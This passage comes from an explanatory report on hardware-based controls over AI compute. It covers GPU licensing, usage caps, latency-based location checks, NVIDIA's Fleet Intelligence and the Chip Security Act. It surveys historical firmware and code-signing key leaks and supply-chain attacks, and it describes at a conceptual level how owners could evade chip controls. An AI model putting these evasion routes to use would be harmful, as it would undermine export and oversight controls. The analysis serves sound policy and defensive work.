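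Petrie argues that chip makers should not make the licensing decisions because they have a conflict of interest. For example, they might want to avoid bad publicity from refusing a customer. His design gives those decisions to a regulator, but the manufacturer can still override any of them in firmware. The regulator's independence therefore depends on the controls on the manufacturer's signing service.

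One way to avoid this failure is to put the regulator's key and the licence check into hardware that firmware cannot change, as some designs for embedded off-switches do. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates this kind of on-chip metering as plausible but lacking working prototypes.

Usage caps have the same weakness as licences. Ansari notes that the H100 already counts its operations and its traffic with other chips, and that a cap could build on those counters. But the counters were designed for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces, so whoever signs the firmware could probably falsify the count. Electricity use would still provide some outside evidence that a site is running a lot of hardware, though it cannot distinguish AI training from, say, a large climate simulation.

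Attestation is the best remaining protection after a bad firmware image removes a licence check or cap, because the chip's report would contain an unfamiliar hash. A regulator could demand a report with every licence application. This works on owners who still want licences, but it does little about a smuggled chip running modified firmware, because its owner has no reason to apply for one or send a report.

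### Proving where a chip is

Location checks are designed to do less than licensing. They show that a chip has moved, or that nobody can confirm where it is, but the chip keeps working. A licence check can stop a chip from working even if nobody has found it.

Foster describes a check based on the speed of light. A trusted device with a known position stands in or near the data centre. It sends a GPU a random challenge, the GPU signs the challenge with a secret key inside the chip, and the device times the reply. If the reply arrives within 10 microseconds, the signal cannot have travelled more than 3 kilometres in total:

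> Maximum distance = (3 × 10^8 metres per second × 10^-5 seconds) ÷ 2 = 1,500 metres

That is just under a mile, which matches Foster's figure. Signals travel more slowly in optical fibre, so the limit is nearer 1,000 metres in fibre. The chip must also compute its signature within the 10 microseconds. Delay can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but nothing can make it seem closer, so a slow network causes false alarms and does not help a smuggler.

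A wrongly signed GPU image would do little for an attacker if the hardware keeps the secret key where firmware cannot read it. The image could stop the chip from answering, but the owner can already do that by unplugging it. The image could not make a GPU in another country answer in time. If firmware can read the secret key, however, a malicious image could copy it to another device near the trusted one, and that device could answer for a GPU that has been moved away. Buyers of such a system should ask the chip maker whether GPU firmware can ever read the key.

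The trusted device also runs signed software. Foster suggests that a locked-down iPhone connected to the data centre's network could serve as a cheap trusted device. Apple signs the software that iPhones run, so the location check would depend on Apple's signing key too. Someone who could load malicious software onto the phone could make it report the wrong position, or report replies that it never received.

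### What Fleet Intelligence relies on

NVIDIA has a location tool in use, but it works quite differently from Foster's design. NVIDIA announced the tool, later named Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional service that customers would install themselves to monitor the temperature, power use and performance of GPUs.

On 30 November 2026 NVIDIA said it would require some cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, which would use the tool to show US Commerce Department auditors which chips they have and where. NVIDIA said the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and that it would also check customers' sites after delivery. The company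 gave no start date, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), and has not disclosed any penalties, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

The main part of Fleet Intelligence is an agent, a small open-source program that runs on the server's operating system. It reads data from the GPUs and sends it to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. The agent cannot change a GPU's settings, so it cannot disable a chip.

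The agent can also collect attestation evidence. According to NVIDIA's technical description of May 2026, NVIDIA's own attestation service checks each GPU's report against the company's approved values, daily or on demand, and returns a pass or a fail. These checks work on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on Hopper GPUs such as the H100, so the tool has no such evidence for them.

The same description does not explain how the tool would verify a location. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool estimates location from the agent's data and from communications latency, the time messages take to travel. If the messages cross the internet, this gives a much looser limit on distance than Foster's local device does. A round trip of 10 milliseconds is consistent with any distance up to 1,500 kilometres. Attestation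 does not help, because a genuine GPU with approved firmware passes wherever it is.

An owner who wanted to hide a move would not need anybody's signing key. The agent runs on the owner's server, where the owner can stop it or cut its connection. NVIDIA would then see a gap in the data and have to find out whether the cause was a fault or a diversion. The pressure on customers to keep it running is commercial, since they want NVIDIA to keep supplying them and regulators to keep approving their purchases. In an interview for *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, a reseller with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if promising to do so helped customers get approval.

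The firmware signing key matters more for attestation. If an outsider stole only that key and signed a bad image, the image should fail NVIDIA's check, but an insider or a legal order might compromise more than the key. NVIDIA signs the firmware, produces the reference values, certifies the GPUs and runs the service that compares their measurements with those values, so the evidence used to check the firmware comes from the company that signed it.

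### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

NVIDIA's requirement is a condition it sets for its own customers, but the *Chip Security Act* (2025) would make some form of diversion check a legal duty for advanced chips that leave the United States. Members of both parties introduced the bill in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, with Foster among the sponsors. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* page.

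*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main passages of the committee's version. The Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered exports. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible on the date of enactment. It can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and the definition expressly includes periodic on-site audits.

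Because that definition is broad, the law's dependence on signing keys would vary with the mechanism Commerce chose. The Congressional Budget Office's report on the bill, CBO (2026), lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A legal attestation is a formal statement by a company, not a signed report produced by a chip. If Commerce chose audits and company statements, the policy would still work after the loss of every firmware key in the server. If it chose a location signal from the GPU, the design questions about secret keys and trusted devices would apply.

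Inspections do not depend on signing keys, but they can still be unreliable. Foster recounts that NVIDIA inspected a data centre in Singapore and found everything in order, then returned a week or two later to find the building empty. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, which gives a dishonest owner time to prepare. The criticism of the wording is fair, but Commerce could still choose to make its audits unannounced.

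The committee's version would also require companies to tell Commerce whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination, after a reasonable time to check or repair it. A bad firmware image that stopped a chip from providing this confirmation would therefore trigger a report, even without proof of smuggling. Companies would also have to report evidence of tampering.

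In June 2026 Huizenga, the bill's lead sponsor in the House, proposed adding chip security provisions to the annual defence bill, in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*. By early December the Act had cleared most of the negotiations over the final defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported for Bloomberg on 4 December that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had approved its inclusion on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Her unnamed sources said the Act had undergone minimal changes and that the final text could appear within days. The Act was likely to become law, but Congress had not yet released or passed the package, so the committee's version is only a guide to what the Act will require.

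#### Whether the tracking is feasible

The industry has questioned whether chip makers can do this. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, wrote in March 2026 that the requirements were "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Former congressional staff members say NVIDIA told them in 2025 that the tracking would require entirely new technology and be easy to fool, according to Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which draws on reporting by Semafor.

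Foster, however, told MIT Technology Review in November 2026 that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). He said they never put this in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation.

The Fleet Intelligence announcement is strong evidence that location checks are possible, but it does not show whether they are easy to fool. The tool runs on servers whose owners have agreed to install it, while the Act is mainly aimed at owners who may want to deceive such a tool.

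### Foster's plan for licences to operate chips

Before the Chip Security Act was introduced, Foster told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and to stop those without a proper licence from starting up. The Act, which he and his colleagues introduced, would require tracking but only called for a study of blocking unlicensed chips. It would let officials locate diverted chips but not disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) explains.

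The committee's version leaves some room for stronger measures. Commerce would have two years to assess "enhanced" mechanisms, and could then take up to two more years to require them. Even if Commerce included licensing among these mechanisms, the requirement might not come until about the end of 2030.

Foster intends to move sooner and says he will introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Each chip would have to verify its licence before it could connect. He has not published the bill's text, so it is too early to say who would issue the licences, how long they would last or where the chip would store the issuer's public key.

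In his 2025 talk, Foster describes licences that expire on a date, perhaps six months after issue. The chip would check the date against a trusted timer each time it starts. This is simpler for owners than a meter, and restarting the chip would not use up any of their allowance. But unlike with Petrie's meter, a chip that stayed on could keep running after its licence expired, unless the firmware also checked the date while running.

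Foster says his plan needs secure boot that nobody can bypass. He found NVIDIA's public documents ambiguous about whether its GPUs have a debug mode that skips secure boot. He says exported chips must not have such a mode, and he also asks for rollback protection. Neither safeguard would stop a new firmware image signed with the manufacturer's key.

### NVIDIA's case against "single-point controls"

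NVIDIA opposes disabling chips remotely. In August 2025, soon after Chinese regulators summoned the company over claims that it could track and disable its chips, its chief security officer published a post against "single-point controls". He argued that building kill switches and backdoors into chips "would be a gift to hackers" (quoted by Freedom Bunker). The worry is that anyone who captures such a control gains power over every chip that obeys it. That December, NVIDIA wrote that its GPUs have no kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology.

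Signed firmware already concentrates control in the chipmaker. NVIDIA could sign an image that stops its chips from computing, and so could an attacker with its key. Offline licensing would use this existing power, so the objection to a single point of control applies to NVIDIA's current products as well.

This reply leaves part of NVIDIA's argument unanswered. An owner who suspects that an update will disable a chip can decline to install it. Under a licensing scheme, the chip stops working unless the regulator keeps approving it, so inaction no longer protects the owner. The scheme also creates a new target, because someone who destroyed the regulator's key or kept its licensing service offline could stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong.

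How quickly that would happen depends on the length of the licences. With 6.8-day licences and no spares, a fleet in constant use would stop within a week. Six-month licences would usually leave time for repairs, but a smuggled chip could run for up to six months after the regulator decided to cut it off. Foster's split key is more useful here than against bad firmware, since any four of the six countries could keep issuing licences if the other two lost their keys.

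## Keys that were stolen, published or never secret

Since 2022, PC makers and their suppliers have repeatedly lost control of keys that sign firmware, and some have sold machines that trust test keys. Most of the documented cases involve ordinary computers, though several of the companies also make servers.

### Lenovo's Boot Guard keys

In September 2022, LCFC, a Lenovo manufacturing company, had a data breach. About 6 GB of firmware material for machines with Intel's Alder Lake processors appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub. Matrosov and Pagani describe it as a mixture of Intel's reference code, code from the firmware supplier Insyde, Lenovo's additions and several private keys.

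Eight of those keys were for Boot Guard, Intel's start-up check on the device maker's firmware. According to Binarly's *Leaked Intel Boot Guard Keys* (2022), they were the Key Manifest key and the Boot Policy Manifest key for each of four product lines. Anyone with both keys for a product line could sign system firmware that machines in that line would accept.

By July 2023, Binarly had found Intel and Supermicro machines that used a key from the leak. Its *Leaked MSI Source Code with Intel OEM Keys* (2023) reports this finding and describes the leaked keys as still relevant to "numerous devices", but gives no total. In November 2022, Binarly had searched Lenovo's public firmware and found no product that used the eight keys. It had initially concluded that the keys were meant for test builds and would probably never turn up in machines on sale, because an Intel module in the leaked files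 had a debug setting switched on.

Replacing the Boot Policy Manifest key, the lower of the two, would not help because the leak also included the upper key, which is permanent. Binarly therefore considers Boot Guard on the four product lines "compromised forever" and advises treating those machines as if they did not have it.

Lenovo had also weakened the two-key design in some of its ThinkCentre and IdeaCentre desktops by using one key for both roles. In other cases it replaced both keys, then went back to the old ones a few updates later, and Binarly could only guess why. Binarly reports no attacks that used the leaked keys.

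### The MSI breach

In March 2023, an extortion group called Money Message broke into MSI, a Taiwanese maker of PCs and motherboards, and stole its signing keys. The group claimed to have taken 1.5 TB of data, including firmware source code, and demanded about $4 million. MSI did not pay, and the group began publishing the files in early May.

The files contained keys for signing firmware updates on 57 products and Boot Guard keys for 166. The second figure comes from Binarly, which did the analysis, and also appears in the original announcement by its chief executive, Matrosov, which TechPowerUp quotes. Tom's Hardware's *Boot Guard Keys From MSI Hack Posted, Endangering PCs* (2023) also reports 166 systems on the list that Binarly put on GitHub. Help Net Security's *MSI's firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked* (2023) and Dark Reading's *Leak of Intel Boot Guard Keys Could Have Security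 Repercussions for Years* (2023) give 116, which is probably a copying error.

A third kind of key in the files was for debugging. It can sign tokens that let someone with a USB connection control how the device maker's parts of the platform run. On some low-power Intel processors, it can also approve start-up firmware. Matrosov and Pagani consider it more powerful than a Boot Guard key and found it on devices from HP, Lenovo and three smaller makers. Binarly says the key may be left over from pre-production work, in which case finished hardware should reject it.

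MSI cannot withdraw the upper Boot Guard keys from machines it has sold. It told customers to download firmware only from its official website.

Even finding the affected machines was difficult. Richard Hughes, who maintains a firmware updater for Linux, wrote on GNOME Blogs that he wanted to warn MSI owners, as his software already did for the leaked Lenovo keys. He had been waiting since October 2022 for Intel to explain how to read the key hash in a machine's fuses, and he had received no data from MSI. He asked owners of affected machines to send him the hashes.

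Binarly compared the firmware on MSI's website with earlier releases and found no sign that the intruders had added malicious code. The comparison covered only MSI's own downloads, so it could not reveal firmware signed elsewhere with the stolen keys. According to Binarly, other researchers signed a modified image with the keys and installed it on an MSI machine, which showed that the keys work.

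Security specialists disagreed about the danger. John Bambenek of Netenrich, a security company, told Dark Reading that a theft like this usually leads to incidents for years. Bud Broomhead of Viakoo, which secures networked devices, thought the threat was relatively low because an attack would take so many steps. Matrosov and Pagani's 2025 review of the breach does not mention any attack that used the keys, which so far supports Broomhead. His argument would be much weaker for a deployment policy, because the chip's owner already has the machine and can skip the hardest steps.

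### Who generates Boot Guard keys

Intel responded to the MSI leak in a statement to Tom's Hardware on 8 May 2023, saying that system manufacturers generate their own Boot Guard keys and that these were not Intel's signing keys.

In *Chips & Salsa Episode 59*, a post introducing a technical paper on the subject, Intel says it keeps its production keys in hardware security modules (HSMs), tamper-resistant devices that sign without releasing the key, and that to its knowledge none has leaked. It says the Intel keys in the leaks were test keys that it gives to device makers for developing firmware, and that some of them ended up in products.

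Binarly doubted this. When it found one key on machines from two makers, it suggested that Intel might be generating keys for them. After reading Intel's paper, Binarly asked why Intel's own server business would have used a sample key in production. It also complained that nobody was checking finished products against the guidance. Another complaint was that most of the tools for these keys expect to read the private key from an ordinary file.

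Intel's explanation of the shared keys is more convincing. Companies that copy the same example code without replacing the key will all end up with the same key, so a key-generation service isn't needed to explain it. Binarly itself wrote in its 2024 report on PKfail that Intel had distributed the keys in its reference code. But that makes Intel's first statement incomplete, because Intel did supply the keys on those machines. Every company that received the code also received the private keys.

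### Clevo's update packages

Clevo, which builds laptops that other brands sell under their own names, accidentally published its Boot Guard keys in the firmware update packages that customers download. According to Binarly's *Boot Guard cannot be trusted on multiple Clevo-based devices* (2025), a program in the packages contained the private halves of both the upper and lower keys. Members of an online forum noticed the keys, and Thierry Laurion reported the discovery to Binarly in March 2025.

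Binarly found the matching public keys in 15 firmware images. Most were for eight Gigabyte laptop models, and one was for an XPG laptop. The newest image dated from February 2025. CERT Coordination Center's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025) suggests that the full extent is still unclear. The centre, which coordinates reports of security flaws, lists seven of 25 companies and organisations as unaffected. It lists the other 18, including Clevo, Gigabyte, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro, as "unknown".

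Clevo has reportedly removed the software, but this does not affect copies people have already downloaded. As of October 2025, Clevo had not announced a fix, and a firmware update cannot replace the upper key. The centre's note does not report any attacks.

### PKfail and the keys marked "DO NOT TRUST"

AMI is one of the three main suppliers of the software kits that device makers use to build UEFI firmware. Its kits included test Platform Keys for UEFI Secure Boot. AMI marked the certificates "DO NOT TRUST", but many device makers shipped products with the test keys still in place. Binarly published its findings in 2024 and named the problem PKfail.

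One of these keys also became public in January 2023, when someone published a GitHub repository containing AMI's reference code, code from the manufacturer AAEON and the private half of the test key. The key was in an encrypted file, but the password was only four characters long, according to a news report quoted in *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024). The repository stayed online until June 2023, when AMI sent GitHub a copyright complaint.

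The key controls Secure Boot's settings but does not sign firmware. An attacker with administrator access could use it to make a machine accept a malicious boot loader. A policy in a GPU's firmware would not directly depend on the key.

Matrosov and Pagani searched 80,000 firmware images spanning more than ten years and found 22 non-production test keys. These keys appeared in 10% of all the images and in 8% of the images from the most recent four years. The five most common each appeared in 157 to 483 products, from makers including Dell, HP, Lenovo and Supermicro, and one had been in use since 2012. These figures cover all the test keys, though Binarly reports a public leak of only one.

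Binarly's free checking service gave a similar result, finding untrusted keys in 1,380 of 13,125 uploaded images (10.5%). Users chose what to upload, so this was not a random sample. The most common key was the one from GitHub. The slides for Binarly's *PKfail* (2024) list servers, cash machines, payment terminals and voting machines among the affected machines. Users also uploaded 61 images with test keys from Insyde, so AMI's customers were not the only ones to make this mistake.

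Device makers can replace a Platform Key with a firmware update. By October 2025, Matrosov and Pagani had found almost no affected firmware that year, so device makers appear to have largely fixed their new releases. Older machines may never get the fix. Intel's *PKFail* (2024) states that all the Intel products on Binarly's list were no longer supported and would receive no updates. Binarly has demonstrated an attack using the leaked key, but its slides do not report anyone else using the key.

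### Test keys in server management controllers

Supermicro made a similar mistake in its baseboard management controllers. Matrosov and Pagani found in 2024 that it had signed part of the controllers' firmware with a test key. The private half has not leaked. Supermicro could have switched to a production key, but when they gave their talk in 2025, the latest images still contained the test key's public half and signatures made with it. Matrosov and Pagani do not say how many servers are affected, and they mention no attacks.

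The harm from losing such a key would depend on how the controller uses it. *The Keys to the Kingdom and the Intel Boot Process*, by the firmware security company Eclypsium, describes wide variation among manufacturers. Some controllers check no signatures, and others check updates but not the firmware they start from. Some do check at start-up, but read the public key from rewritable memory. In all these cases, someone who can write directly to the controller's memory can bypass the check without stealing a key, which is much harder on controllers that anchor the check in hardware.

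### NVIDIA's stolen certificates

NVIDIA has also lost signing keys, although no public report says they included one for GPU firmware. The company confirmed an intrusion on 23 February 2022 and told reporters that the intruder had taken employee credentials and proprietary information, according to Fox Business' *Nvidia employee credentials, company data leaked in cybersecurity incident*. A group called Lapsus$ claimed to have 1 TB of data. The first 20 GB it released included two code-signing certificates, HotHardware's *Oh Great, Hackers Are Using Stolen NVIDIA Certificates To Sign Windows Malware* reports. Anyone with the private keys for those certificates could sign Windows programs and drivers in NVIDIA's name.

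The certificates were still usable, although they had expired in 2014 and 2018. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate, but ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* explains that Windows applies different rules to certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The leak therefore put Windows machines at risk, including those without an NVIDIA product. Administrators could block the certificates on the machines they managed.

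Criminals used the certificates within days. Threatpost (2022) lists signed copies of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing login details, along with backdoors and programs for controlling a computer remotely.

Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware* reports that the stolen data also included firmware and hardware schematics. During the extortion, Lapsus$ demanded that NVIDIA release firmware to remove the limits on cryptocurrency mining from its consumer GPUs. Those limits restricted how the GPUs could be used, much like a deployment policy. A group with the firmware signing key could have tried to make the firmware itself, so the demand is some evidence that Lapsus$ did not have the key.

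### Android platform certificates

Later in 2022, Google's Android security team disclosed that someone had signed malware with the platform certificates of several companies, including Samsung, LG and the chip maker MediaTek. A device maker uses its platform certificate to sign the core of the Android system. Any other app signed with the same certificate can request the system's privileges, which give it extensive access to the user's data.

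Google did not explain how the keys had leaked or how many devices trusted them. The keys do not sign the code that starts the phone, so this was not a loss of firmware keys. Google advised the companies to replace the certificates, which they can do through system updates, and to sign fewer apps with them.

Outsiders learned of this exposure only because of the malware. In the MSI and Clevo cases, the keys became public, but nobody has reported an attack. One likely reason is that criminals can send a signed app or driver to thousands of strangers, while replacing firmware usually requires deeper access to each machine.

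### EntrySign, where nobody needed the key

In 2025, Google's researchers disclosed EntrySign, a flaw in AMD's microcode check that came from how the processor computed the digest that the signature covers. AMD's private signing key stayed secret.

Nobody has a practical way to find two files with the same digest under an ordinary hash function such as SHA-384, even knowing exactly how the function works. AMD instead used a message authentication code, which takes a secret key as well as the file. Such codes are designed to let two parties who share a key detect changes made by anyone else, but someone who knows the key can construct different files that produce the same output.

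AMD's design depended on a secret that had to be inside every processor that checked an update. Anyone who extracted it from one chip could have used it against every other chip that shared it. The researchers, whom Matrosov and Pagani quote, found that AMD had used the example key from a NIST publication and reused it from the first Zen processors until at least Zen 4.

The chip still required a valid signature, but Hash(image) in the acceptance rule no longer tied that signature to one image. Moving AMD's private key to a better HSM or requiring more people to approve each signature would not have helped. An expert review of the checking code might have caught the error.

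The flaw affected several generations of processors, including server models. Someone with high-level access to a machine could change how the processor executed instructions, for example by making its random number generator always return 4. AMD could repair the check without replacing its signing key, and issued updates that server and PC makers then had to distribute. Matrosov and Pagani report no attacks but warn that altered microcode is very difficult to detect.

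### Whether an AI accelerator's key has leaked

No public report describes a leaked root firmware key for a data-centre AI accelerator, from NVIDIA or any other manufacturer. The firmware keys in the Lenovo, MSI and Clevo leaks belonged to device makers or came from example code, and Intel says that its production keys are safe. The absence of reports is mildly reassuring, because if NVIDIA's key were circulating among criminals, modified GPU firmware would probably have appeared for sale. People have wanted such firmware since at least the mining limits of 2021.

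The lack of reports is much weaker evidence against a quiet theft. Lenovo's and MSI's losses became known because someone published the files, and Clevo published its own. An intelligence agency that stole a key would have good reason to keep the theft secret and use the key rarely. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 90% of thefts by criminal gangs become public but only 10% of thefts by intelligence agencies do. Hearing of no theft would then cut the odds of a gang theft by 90%, but the odds of an agency theft by only 10%.

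Even a published key can go unnoticed in products. Binarly did not find products using the keys from the Lenovo leak until 2023, and AMI's test keys were in products for about twelve years before PKfail drew attention to them. Binarly could at least compare known keys with a large collection of PC firmware, but outsiders know much less about the keys in AI accelerators. A regulator should therefore ask the manufacturer for evidence of how it has protected the key, rather than assume the key is safe because no compromise has been reported.

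### Causes that recur

Four weaknesses recur in these cases. The table leaves out the NVIDIA and Android certificates because the public accounts do not cover how the companies stored them.

| Case | Private key kept with code or tools | One key shared across products or makers | Test or example key in products | Another company involved in supplying or holding the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenovo, 2022 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by Intel's account | Yes, Intel |
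| MSI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Possibly, for the debug key | Unclear |
| Clevo, 2025 | Yes, in update packages | Yes | No sign of it | Yes, Clevo for the laptop brands |
| PKfail, 2024 | Yes, for the leaked key | Yes | Yes | Yes, AMI |
| Supermicro controllers, 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |
| EntrySign, 2025 | Does not apply | Yes, across generations | Yes | No |

If a company keeps private keys beside its source code, anyone who steals the code can take the keys too. Many developers, contractors and build machines need the code, but hardly any need the private key, and each copy of the code gives an intruder another chance to steal both. Matrosov and Pagani found private keys that companies had left unencrypted or protected with easily guessed passwords. Lapsus$ took source code, among other data, from NVIDIA, and would probably also have taken a production key stored in the same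 place.

When makers share a key, a breach at one company can expose the others' customers, so each company has to follow breaches at all the others. Supermicro told PC Gamer in 2023 that, based on its review so far, the MSI breach did not affect its products (*Intel Boot Guard private keys have reportedly leaked*). Even if that was correct, its customers could still have been exposed, because Binarly had found a key from the earlier Lenovo leak on Supermicro machines.

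Test keys get into products because they work just as production keys do, unless someone has programmed the chip to distinguish them. The words "DO NOT TRUST" in a certificate have no effect on the check. Intel says it gave device makers extensive guidance and training, but test keys still ended up in products. A more reliable safeguard is an automatic test that compares the keys in each finished image, and in the fuses of a sample machine, with a list of known test keys. Manufacturers could have done this before shipping, since Binarly has found many of these mistakes from outside by making much the same comparison.

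Suppliers make it harder to know who has a copy of a private signing key. A customer who buys a Gigabyte laptop may never have heard of Clevo, although Clevo's keys determine what firmware the laptop accepts. NVIDIA appears less exposed because it signs its own GPU firmware, but a buyer should ask the server maker which suppliers have ever held its private keys.

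## Malicious or mistaken firmware signed with keys that were never stolen

A manufacturer can prevent most key thefts by keeping the private key in a hardware security module (HSM). But an HSM can't detect malicious or faulty firmware, and it signs any digest submitted by a person or machine with permission to use the key.

Bad firmware can get a valid signature in four ways without anyone stealing the key:

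- An intruder breaks into the company's network and submits code to the signing service.
- An intruder alters a genuine release before the company signs it.
- A reviewer approves harmful code that someone else has submitted.
- An employee signs a release without authority or in error.

The best-documented cases involve ordinary software and update programs, but companies sign chip firmware in much the same way.

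### Malicious code submitted for signing

In September 2012, Adobe announced that someone had used its code-signing certificate to sign malware. Adobe (2012) describes two malicious utilities from a single source, one that extracts password hashes from Windows and another that appears to be a harmful add-on for web servers. They were signed on 25 and 26 July, about two months before the announcement.

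Adobe kept the private key in an HSM at a physically secure site, and a spokeswoman said that nobody had extracted it, according to iTnews' *Hackers raid Adobe, compromise certificate to sign malware*. SiliconANGLE's *Adobe Signing Certificate Hijacked, Company Will Revoke* (2012) quotes Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, who believed that the intruders first broke into another Adobe machine and then reached a build server, which turns source code into finished programs. From there, without needing to extract the key, they requested signatures through the same protocol that Adobe used for its own products.

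The HSM kept the key secret, but Adobe had given a build server permission to use it even though the server did not meet the company's own configuration standards. Computerwoche's *Hackers compromise Adobe server, use it to digitally sign malicious files* reports that Arkin said the company was investigating why its process for granting access to code signing had missed this.

Adobe shut down its signing system, reissued its products with a new certificate, and revoked the old one for all code signed after 10 July 2012, leaving earlier signatures valid. A chip maker would find this harder because the chip does not check when firmware was signed, so revoking the key would also block legitimate releases signed with it.

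#### The attack on ASUS updates

ShadowHammer, an attack on the Taiwanese computer maker ASUS, may have worked in a similar way. It ran from June to November 2018, according to the security company Kaspersky, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Malware Installed in Asus Computers through Hacked Update Process* (2019). The attackers put a backdoor into ASUS Live Update, a program that comes with many of the company's computers, and distributed it from ASUS's own servers with valid ASUS signatures. Live Update also delivers BIOS and UEFI firmware, as the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's summary *ShadowHammer* notes, but the malware that Kaspersky analysed was a Windows program that downloaded more malware.

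Kaspersky found that more than 57,000 of its own users had installed the backdoored version, and estimated that the total might exceed a million. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2019-007* (2019) gives an estimate of about 500,000. The attackers targeted only about 600 computers, which they identified by the addresses of their network adapters. The backdoor stayed quiet on every other machine, which made it very hard to notice. Someone who wanted to defeat a chip policy could likewise use firmware that behaves normally except on chips with particular device IDs, so tests on any other chip would find nothing wrong.

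The ASUS key may not have stayed secret. In its full analysis, Kaspersky concludes that the attackers most likely either copied the certificates or abused a machine on ASUS's network that had them installed. Kaspersky also saw genuine ASUS programs signed with another certificate, of a type subject to stricter rules, including hardware requirements. It believes that the attackers could not access the signing device for that certificate. If so, the hardware protected its key, but Windows also accepted ASUS's less protected certificates. A chip maker therefore has to secure every key that its chips accept, including old keys and those for minor products.

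ASUS had used the same two certificates on at least 3,000 legitimate files, which made the certificates hard to revoke. A month after Kaspersky reported the attack, ASUS was still signing new software with one of them.

### Code altered before signing

SolarWinds makes Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. Between March and June 2020, it released Orion updates that contained a backdoor. According to SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack*, the intruders placed malware on the system that built Orion and never modified the stored source code. CrowdStrike, a security company that worked on the investigation, explains in *SUNSPOT* that the malware replaced one source file during a build and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds then signed the finished program and sent it to customers as an ordinary update, as Krebs on Security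 (2021) describes.

A developer who reviewed the stored code would have found nothing wrong with it, and honest, careful people could still have approved a signed release that contained the backdoor. This is a serious problem for any plan in which a regulator inspects the source code of a licensing scheme, because the regulator also needs evidence that the signed image was built from that code.

SolarWinds found that the intruders had been in its systems for at least nine months before a trial run in October 2019, in which they inserted harmless test code to see whether anyone would notice. By the time the attack became public in December 2020, they had had access for almost two years. CrowdStrike found that they had also added checks to keep the malware from causing build errors, which would have led developers to investigate.

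Up to 18,000 customers downloaded the affected versions, but SolarWinds estimates that the intruders hacked fewer than 100 of them. In CISA's *Joint Statement* (2021), the US agencies investigating the attack called the group "likely Russian in origin" and said they had identified fewer than ten affected federal agencies by then. The United States later linked the attack to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, according to SecurityWeek.

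The gap between 18,000 and 100 would probably be much smaller in an attack on a chip policy. Some Orion customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access, where the backdoor could not contact the intruders. Firmware that skips a licence check works offline, and an owner who wants to avoid the restriction will install it on purpose.

SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments and comparing the results. An intruder would have to make the same change in all three to avoid detection by that comparison.

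### Harmful code that passed review

Windows does not normally install a driver unless Microsoft has signed it. In June 2021 the German security company G DATA received an automatic alert about a driver called Netfilter. According to G DATA's *Microsoft signed a malicious Netfilter rootkit* (2021), its analysts suspected a false alarm because Microsoft had signed the driver, but it turned out to be a rootkit, which is malware that gives an attacker deep, hidden control of a computer. The Record's *Microsoft admits to signing a malicious rootkit driver* reports that Microsoft acknowledged signing a series of these drivers by mistake.

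The person or group behind Netfilter had submitted the drivers through Microsoft's certification programme for hardware makers. Microsoft's *Investigating and Mitigating Malicious Drivers* (2021) reports no evidence that the signing certificate was exposed and states that the signing infrastructure was not compromised. The attack was limited to video games in China and aimed to fake a player's location. The signed driver was therefore a way around a location rule, although that rule was much simpler than those proposed for AI chips.

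Microsoft suspended the account, added the drivers to its antivirus software, and promised to improve its checks on partners and submissions. But the same method worked again the following year. Microsoft (2022) reports that several developer accounts had submitted malicious drivers to get its signature, and that attackers had probably used the signed drivers to help deploy ransomware. It suspended the accounts in early October 2022, after another attempt on 29 September. Sophos' *Microsoft revokes malicious drivers in Patch Tuesday culling* reports that some of these drivers disabled security software.

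NVIDIA should be less exposed to this mistake than Microsoft, which reviews drivers from many outside companies. NVIDIA signs firmware for its own GPUs and can examine each release more closely. But a reviewer can still miss a deliberate flaw in a colleague's or supplier's code.

A flaw in signed firmware can be as useful to a chip's owner as a missing licence check. Petrie warns that owners could exploit a single vulnerable release indefinitely on chips last updated before that release, because the chips' rollback counters still allow it. He recommends testing every release thoroughly and having auditors and researchers from outside the chip industry examine the design. Manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low and avoiding disruption to their customers.

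### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

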